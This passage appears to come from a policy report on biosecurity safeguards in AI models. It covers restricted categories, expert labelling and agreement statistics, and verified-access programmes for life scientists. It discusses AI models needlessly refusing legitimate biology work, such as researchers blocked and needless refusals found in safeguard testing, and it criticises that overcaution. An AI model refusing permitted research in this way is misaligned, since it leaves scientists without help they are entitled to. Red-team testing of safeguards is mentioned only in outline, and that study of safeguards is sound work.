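APHIS (2024) predicted that removing *Brucella* from the list would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". Its main precedent is the fungus that causes Valley fever, a lung disease. The fungus came off the list in 2012, and APHIS reports that more research followed, but doesn't compare the increase with what would have happened anyway. It is probably too early to measure the effect for *Brucella*, since a cattle vaccine takes years to develop and test.

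### From laboratory rules to chatbot blocks

A chatbot block is much milder than any of these interventions. It delays a question, and the scientist can often use another model, ask a colleague or search the literature. Quick and his colleague were delayed by a few minutes, whereas the tuberculosis researchers lost their funding. The rise in the cost of anthrax papers is therefore not a sound basis for predicting the effects of AI safeguards, since much of that cost came from guards, inventories and building work, which a chatbot user doesn't need.

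The laboratory rules took away freedoms that scientists already had, whereas the block on Fable withholds a tool that didn't exist before June 2026. A biologist without Fable can still work as she did the year before. But the loss will grow as models improve and other fields adopt them. In Anthropic's protein-design campaign, the models ran the whole computational design stage for up to 48 hours with almost no human help. A block on that kind of work would stop a stage of research, so the scientist would lose more than the answer to a question.

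The laws are probably a better guide to the type of harm that AI blocks cause than to its size. After 2002, each result took more time and money, even though scientists stayed in the field and published more papers. Counting scientists and papers alone wouldn't have shown the harm. Similarly, a growing number of biologists using chatbots wouldn't prove that the blocks are harmless.

The older rules also did needless damage. Morse notes that they originally applied the same controls to every select agent, which made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. After an executive order in 2010, officials chose 13 agents for the strictest security. Removing *Brucella* from the list took almost ten years from the health department's first public question about it. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology block in eight weeks, so an AI developer has far less excuse for leaving a category too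 wide.

Since 2018, Congress has required the agriculture department, when it compiles its list of animal and plant diseases, to consider whether listing an agent would seriously hinder research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. AI developers could apply the same test to each restricted field, but they would need evidence of both the harm to research and the risk.

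Anthropic is well placed to collect data on these effects. It could compare how long clinicians took to finish similar tasks before and after it revised Fable's biology classifier in August 2026, using people in an unaffected field as a control, much as Dias and colleagues used *Klebsiella*. The comparison would reveal little about dual-use research, which the revision left restricted, but it would provide a first measurement of how much the original block slowed clinicians.

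## How biology experts help set and check the boundary

Data on delays can show that a category is too wide, but someone who knows the biology still has to decide where to set its boundary. Developers consult specialists when they work out how an attacker might use a model, write the rules, label examples and correct mistakes after release. Much of the public information about this work comes from OpenAI's 2025 system card describing the safeguards on ChatGPT agent.

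### Threat modelling

Before OpenAI wrote its taxonomy, it expanded its work with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and brought in a wider group of reviewers, including some from SecureBio. They asked what harm a more capable model might lead to, who might cause it, where an attacker would want AI help and how the company could prevent the harm. They revised their answers over several rounds.

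OpenAI used the results to identify the essential steps where AI would help most. It called a step critical only if several types of attacker would face it, and labeled steps that were common but not essential semi-critical.

The experts also widened the scope of the safeguards. OpenAI's capability threshold concerned novices, but the experts identified a second danger, that a model might directly help other experts create, modify or deploy known threats. OpenAI prepared for both dangers before release. This helps explain why its restrictions extend to professional virology, which a threshold about novices would mostly not cover.

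Biologists can judge how hard a task is, but they have no special knowledge of who would attempt it. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued that anyone assessing the security risks of research must first estimate how likely biological weapons are to threaten a country and how exposed legitimate research is to misuse. Both estimates are very uncertain. An article from PRI (2016), a US public radio organisation, criticised the government's biosecurity advisory board for concentrating on narrow technical issues when it reviewed controversial research on H5N1 bird flu, and for involving intelligence analysts only after issuing its first recommendations. It also called for the involvement of social scientists who study terrorists' motives and abilities.

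### Comments on draft rules

Anthropic hasn't published experts' comments on its revised rules for Fable 5, so readers can't tell whether the experts widened or narrowed the restricted category.

In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, sought public comment on a draft risk category called "CBRN Information", which covered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, biosecurity researchers objected that the category was both too broad and too narrow. It could include general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, and about laboratory chemicals that might give one person a severe allergic reaction. But it missed AI systems that operate laboratory robots, because those provide more than information. The researchers wanted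 NIST to define the category by capabilities that could cause harm on a societal scale to people, animals, plants or the environment.

### Labelling examples

Even good rules leave borderline cases. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on difficult examples that biologists had labeled. It says the labels were "cross calibrated", but doesn't explain how.

Cross-calibration usually means that several people label some of the same examples, compare their answers and discuss the differences until they apply the rules the same way. Suppose one biologist counts any named laboratory technique as detailed help, while another counts only complete instructions. Comparing their labels would reveal the difference, and the developer could clarify the rule. Otherwise a classifier's measured accuracy would depend partly on which biologist labelled which example.

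The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people sort 100 emails. They agree that 90 are ordinary and 2 are spam, and each marks 4 more as spam that the other considers ordinary. Their raw agreement is 92%. But each marked only 6 emails as spam, and if they had each picked 6 at random, they would still have agreed on about 88.7% of the emails on average.

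Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the emails, raw agreement is 92%, but kappa is only about 0.29, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Real labels show the same effect. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raw agreement exceeded 97% for both scams and adult content, but the average kappa across languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content.

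Agreement between annotators also varies widely in published AI safety research. Human annotators for *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, reached a kappa of 0.932 when they rated how much an answer disclosed on a four-level scale. For *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators rated dual-use risk in cybersecurity. Pairs of them gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and were within one level of each other 86.8% of the time. Their chance-corrected score was 0.615, just below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different subjects and use different scales, but it is plausible that people agree more easily on what an answer contains than on how dangerous it is.

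Weidener and colleagues avoided disagreement between experts by using fixed rules for their benchmark's main risk tiers. Marshall and colleagues required consensus for their benchmark, BioTIER, but concede that judgements about risk thresholds are subjective. Requiring consensus makes the test cleaner but leaves out the questions experts disagree on, which a classifier must also handle.

OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may sometimes conflict with expert assessments because experts don't fully agree about dual-use technologies. It accepts this partly because the policy is conservative, and it expects needless refusals to be the more likely mistake. Much of the harm from the experts' disagreement therefore falls on researchers, whose legitimate requests may be refused.

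### How much biosecurity experts disagree

The most direct evidence comes from research review. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), researchers from Stanford University and the iGEM Foundation asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, a student synthetic biology competition. Participants read a short file on each project, answered questions adapted from US government guidance and rated the risk from 1 to 5. They also chose which of eight precautions to recommend, from extra training to stopping the project.

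Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. For two projects, their risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. When the researchers asked what share of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The researchers found no evidence that the experts' risk ratings varied less than the students'.

Two randomly selected experts agreed on about 60% of the precautions, but two people choosing at random would agree on about 58%, given that the experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight. On this rough calculation, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.05.

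Committees reduce the problem but may not remove it. Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop one of the projects. If the eight represent wider opinion, a randomly chosen committee of five would have about a 24% chance of having no member who would want to stop it. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance would be 51%. Two institutions could reach different decisions on the same project only because they chose different reviewers.

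The study probably overstates disagreement in ordinary research review, because the experts worked alone, couldn't question the project teams, and judged four borderline projects. The sample was also small, and every expert came from the United States, Canada or Europe. But a biologist who labels borderline requests for a classifier works in similar conditions, often with much less information than a project file contains.

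Some of the disagreement may have been about definitions. Students rated a project involving psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, as much riskier than the experts did, perhaps because the two groups differed on whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem. A clearer rule would settle that, but not how much risk people should accept in exchange for useful research, which is partly a question of values. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a test of biosecurity refusals therefore has no single correct answer.

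Better evidence can also bring experts closer to agreement. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. People may converge because they learned something or because they don't want to stand out, so a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

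### Correction after release

Once a model is in use, the public supplies cases the experts didn't foresee. User reports, such as those Anthropic collects on Fable's blocks, are a good way to find needless restrictions. But few people are likely to complain that a model helped them too much, so a developer who relied only on complaints would keep loosening the rules.

OpenAI also looks for the opposite error by scanning conversations with ChatGPT agent for possible violations. Specialists in biological threats help review the accounts it flags. The company can ban users and, in extreme cases, may notify the police. When someone discovers a weakness in the safeguards, OpenAI may update its written policy as well as its software.

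OpenAI tested the account reviews before release with two days of traffic from testers acting as attackers. All active testers ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This suggests the process can catch persistent attackers. But OpenAI doesn't describe a matching test with virologists doing ordinary work, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers can tell attackers from virologists.

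The 16 specialists in OpenAI's expert testing campaign, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety, also checked the boundary. Of their 179 submissions, 25 reported needless refusals in safe conversations. Another 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds when scored against a detailed guide. In each of those cases, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after review that its rules allowed the content.

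Outside organisations provide a further check. SecureBio says in its published principles for assessing models that it asks developers for versions close to the one they will release and versions without safety filters. It has published some of its findings independently of the developers. GovAI wants companies to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, which would show whether outside criticism had changed anything.

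### Whose expertise is missing

Biosecurity specialists who advise on a rule may share the blame if a dangerous answer gets through, but they may never hear about it when an overly strict rule causes a working researcher to lose time.

In the iGEM study, none of the experts thought that synthetic biologists were too cautious about risk, whereas 29% of the students did. Yet the experts recommended fewer precautions than the students, possibly because they knew more about the delays and expense involved. So a background in biosecurity doesn't automatically make someone strict. Students are also an imperfect substitute for working scientists.

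Some professions may also be missing from the experts consulted. OpenAI names three fields for its threat modelling, and neither clinical medicine nor agriculture is among them, though the wider group of reviewers may have included both. Anthropic calls its experts "diverse" but names no fields, though much of the revision they commented on concerned clinical and educational questions. Outside benchmarks cover agriculture somewhat better. The tasks by Wintermute and colleagues include plant biology, and BioTIER covers diseases of crops and livestock.

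These gaps matter because a virologist may not know how a restriction affects a clinic or a farm. US officials removed *Brucella* from the Select Agent list after veterinarians and livestock owners explained how the rules obstructed vaccine trials.

### Confidential rules and unnamed experts

Outsiders can't easily check whether a gap in expertise has distorted the rules, because most of the rules are confidential. OpenAI says the withheld details could help attackers, and its work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports this. OpenAI gave the institute its policy text and its monitors' reasoning, and reports that this made it easier for the institute to find weaknesses than it would be for a malicious user.

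Sharing the rules privately is a reasonable compromise, but the institute was looking for ways past the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone with the same access looking for needless restrictions.

The security argument is much weaker for basic facts about the experts. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that, say, 12 virologists had labelled the examples and agreed on 80% of them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. However, STREAM covers tests of dangerous capabilities, not the labelling of restricted content.

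The table shows what two developers and two outside benchmark teams have published about the experts they used.

| Work the experts did | Number of experts | Fields | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: threat modelling | Not given | Biosecurity, virology, computational biology | No figure |
| OpenAI: labelling the monitor's test | Not given | Biology | "Cross calibrated", but no figure |
| OpenAI: testing the safeguards | 16 | Biosafety-relevant PhDs | No figure |
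| Anthropic: commenting on the Fable 5 rules | Not given | Not given | No figure |
| Marshall and colleagues: writing BioTIER | 15 | Virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields | Consensus on every question |
| Wintermute and colleagues: writing BioSecBench-Refusal | 14 | Life sciences, including virology and plant biology | Internal peer review, but no figure |

OpenAI reports how many people test its safeguards, but not how many label the examples on either side of the boundary. It also doesn't report how often those labelers agree, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the monitor's apparent errors were cases on which biologists would disagree.

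## Wider access for verified researchers

A virologist whose vaccine project falls inside a restricted category needs the developer to apply different rules to her, because a more accurate classifier would help her little. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer some life scientists verified access, loosening the safeguards after checking who the researcher or institution is and what the work is for. A question that gets a full answer in a vaccine company's verified account might get only a general overview, or a weaker model's answer, in an unverified user's account.

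### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's special access programme for life-science research gives institutions a less restricted version of its ordinary services. The programme is open only to select institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the models. If OpenAI approves an institution, the models may give it more detailed answers in dual-use areas, including detail that OpenAI withholds from the public under the high-risk category. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization "or other acute risks" and continues to monitor for abuse.

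The other route is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to trusted organisations in June 2026. It is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training on life-science data, and OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The main safeguard is restricting who can use it.

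OpenAI checks whether an applicant has a legitimate life-science or related mission, a credible use for the model, suitable research oversight, and the ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which are meant to catch fraudulent applicants and those OpenAI couldn't hold to account. Selected government bodies have a separate route for approved work such as public-health preparedness and biodefence.

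OpenAI approves the organisation, and the organisation decides which of its staff have a legitimate need for the model. OpenAI may therefore never vet the individual scientists who use it. The organisation must also guard against misuse by insiders and remove access for people who no longer need it.

Rosalind still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI doesn't block the model's answers in real time, so it checks afterwards for signs of weapons work and for use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, account activity, information from customers and sometimes specialist reviewers. OpenAI can then ask the customer for information, require security improvements, or narrow or withdraw its access to the model.

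Rosalind is only modestly better at biology than GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's tests, it scored 63.4% on a set of life-science research tasks, against 58.8% for GPT-5.5. On questions about why unpublished laboratory procedures had failed, it scored 53.3% against 44.1%. On virology troubleshooting, which OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it for, it did slightly worse, scoring 51.2% against 53.7%.

For many approved users, the larger gain is probably that their requests aren't blocked. Rosalind users don't have to get past the filter that stopped so many of Wintermute and colleagues' routine tasks. A virologist might reasonably prefer a model that answers her questions, even if it is slightly worse at virology.

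### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it similarly planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By 27 August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government.

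In September, Anthropic named this the Life Sciences Verification Program and described it a little more cautiously. The June plan had been to remove the biology safeguards for participants. Under the September description, participants use Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different set of biology safeguards, which Anthropic calls "safeguards designed for professional research and development activities", and all other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcements exactly what the new set still blocks.

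The programme was at first invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations, according to Research & Development World. By November, Anthropic was telling life-science researchers that they could apply for Mythos 5.2, the current version. Its product page no longer mentions a limit to US organisations, but it doesn't list the eligible countries.

Press accounts of the September beta describe two kinds of authorisation. A standard authorisation covers a team and must be renewed every year, while a high-risk one covers a single project and must be renewed every six months. According to these accounts, Anthropic monitors use after the fact and keeps data for 30 days in both cases.

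Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its Mythos 5.2 page. This could deter a company with unpatented molecules or a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is developing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run the automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data can have the same terms for Mythos 5.2. The page lists no such exception for life scientists.

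### Judging the user as well as the request

The table shows how the two companies would treat three requests, judging by their descriptions. Some entries are inferences, because neither company publishes its full rules.

| Access | How a virus enters a cell | Detailed help with growing a weakened virus for a vaccine | Help with making a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, general public | Answered | General overview only | Refused |
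| OpenAI's special access programme | Answered | More detail allowed | Refused |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Answered | Answered | Refused |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Usually answered | Passed to an Opus model, which may also block it | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, through the verification programme | Answered | Probably answered | Refused |

Only the middle column, dual-use research, depends much on who is asking. A developer still needs a hazard taxonomy to decide which requests belong there. For verified users, the line between dual-use research and weapons work matters more than before, because it is the main content restriction that still applies to them. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public explanations concern the line between ordinary biology and dual-use research instead.

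Verification also changes what counts as a mistake. A classifier that blocks an unverified user's request for help growing a virus may have applied the rule correctly, but the same block would be a false positive if the request came from an approved vaccine team. A developer that offers both kinds of access would have to publish separate error rates, since a combined figure would mix results from two different rules.

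The declared purpose matters too. Suppose OpenAI approves one customer for cancer research and another for veterinary vaccines, and both start asking detailed questions about a poultry virus. Only the cancer researchers' questions might prompt a review, because they fall outside the approved purpose. This check is sensible, but research changes direction, and a cancer laboratory may have a good reason to become interested in a bird virus. Anthropic reportedly authorises single projects, which would tie access even more closely to a stated purpose, and the renewal every six months would let reviewers compare the plan with what the team did.

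Institutional review gives a developer time and context that a classifier doesn't have. OpenAI accepts that some legitimate Rosalind work may need this review, which makes its safeguards more like research oversight.

Reviewers who monitor use after the fact cannot take back an answer, so monitoring works best against an attacker who needs many answers and could be stopped partway through. It would do little if a single answer solved an expert's last remaining problem.

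The earlier rule for setting a classifier's cut-off also helps to show how low the chance of misuse must be among verified users. In a hypothetical case where misuse of an answer does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate user, the developer should refuse anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it. If the chance is 1 in 5,000 for an anonymous user and 1 in 50,000 for a verified one, the developer should answer only the verified user.

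But the verified user is also more skilled. If she could do ten times as much damage with the answer, the acceptable chance of misuse falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the developer should refuse her as well. If refusing her would also do ten times as much harm, because her research is valuable, the limit returns to 1 in 10,000 and the developer should answer. Verified access makes sense when checks reduce the chance of misuse by more than expertise raises the possible damage, after allowing for the value of the work. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so this rule can't settle who should get access, but it does explain why a PhD alone is not enough reason to lift a block.

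### Who may be left out

OpenAI's conditions favour large institutions. A pharmaceutical company probably already has a service agreement, a biosafety committee and staff who manage computer accounts. A four-person laboratory may do equally careful science without any of these, and an independent researcher has no institution to apply through.

The conditions have a purpose in biology because institutions train staff, inspect laboratories and can notice when someone's behaviour changes. A developer that accepted a lone applicant would not have this help with safety.

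According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, independent security researchers, software maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for verification as individuals. They describe their security work, provide details for an identity check and attest to certain security controls. For now they can get only one level of access, called Defense. A similar limited tier might suit an independent computational biologist, but the two fields differ in important ways. Security researchers often have a public record of flaws found and fixed, and companies can patch faulty software but not a pathogen.

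Students can get access more easily if an established scientist can vouch for them. Anthropic already uses this approach for its discounted subscriptions for scientists. Once it verifies a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) at an academic or nonprofit institution, that investigator can add the lab's other researchers. These subscriptions don't give access to restricted biology, so a scientist can pass one of Anthropic's identity checks and still have biology requests blocked on Fable.

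Nationality and location are harder to overcome. The writer in Nigeria who wanted help designing a Lassa fever vaccine could not have joined Anthropic's programme when it admitted only US organisations, even if the laboratory had excellent credentials. Lassa is a public-health problem in Nigeria, and researchers close to the outbreak may have the strongest reason to ask. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

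Government involvement helps because officials may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. It can also make access to a research tool depend on foreign policy. In 2026, even approved organisations temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

Giving verified researchers wider access might concentrate advanced biology in a few rich institutions. The history of the Select Agent rules is mildly reassuring, because no small group of institutions came to control that field, although some foreign collaboration declined. The rules for AI access could make concentration more or less likely. Small laboratories can take part more easily because computing work needs no high-containment building, but a private company can turn away an applicant without giving a reason.

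Lack of access matters more as the restricted models improve. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed, across 12 targets, bound to their target in laboratory tests, well above the usual rate. A laboratory without access can still use the Opus models, within the limits of their safeguards. OpenAI's card for Rosalind and Anthropic's announcements give no figures for applications, approvals or waiting times, so readers can't tell from them how many suitable scientists these programmes turn away.

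### Credentials and intent

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who might have been using Claude for biological weapons research, though it had not established their purpose. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the researchers connected with one case included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic acted on a pattern of activity because individual requests in biology can look legitimate.

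Anthropic argued that sophisticated actors know AI developers are looking for dangerous uses and exploit the dual-use nature of biology, which gives them a kind of "plausible deniability", as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. This is probably true of some of them. But an honest virologist would also say that her work had a legitimate purpose, and she would be telling the truth, so an innocent explanation can't count as evidence of guilt.

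These blocks show how little a credential check might have settled, though they didn't test Anthropic's verification programme, which was then admitting only selected US organisations. A virologist at a military institution may be working on a vaccine for soldiers, on a weapon, or on a project whose real purpose only her superiors know. Her degree, publications and employer could all be genuine in each case. Most of the scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed that their work was basic or defensive, and would have passed such a check honestly.

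Verification is much better at keeping out novices than experts. Someone with a basic science education and a plan to cause harm would struggle to persuade an institution with a biosafety committee to apply on their behalf. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are about this kind of person. But the wider restrictions on Fable are aimed mainly at well-resourced teams of experts, which are far more likely to have proper laboratories and real qualifications. A state could supply both.

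This is presumably one reason for starting with US organisations. Country is a crude substitute for intent, but it is much easier to check. Restricting access by country excludes laboratories run by hostile governments, along with every honest scientist who works in the same country. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in some regions, and Tom's Guide reports that one of the blocked researchers was in such a region. A scientist there has no approved way to show that their work is harmless.

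Verification makes users accountable even when it can't reveal their intent. A verified user has given a name, an employer and a purpose, so the developer knows whom to ask when something looks wrong and can compare the stated purpose with the actual use. That may deter an individual who fears exposure, but it would matter less to someone whose institution supports the misuse. Customer-run monitoring has the same limitation. Anthropic says that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer will by default carry out any human review of flagged activity. A hospital might do this well, but an institution running a weapons project would be reviewing its own staff.

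Blocking an account can also do more harm than blocking a question. If some of the scientists Anthropic blocked in September were doing legitimate work, they lost the model for everything, including writing code and summarising papers. Acting on suspicion can still be right when the possible harm is a pandemic and proof may never come, but it makes a way to correct mistakes more important. OpenAI can ask a Rosalind customer for information before withdrawing the model, which is a good start, but the system card describes no appeal for a customer who thinks OpenAI has misread the research.
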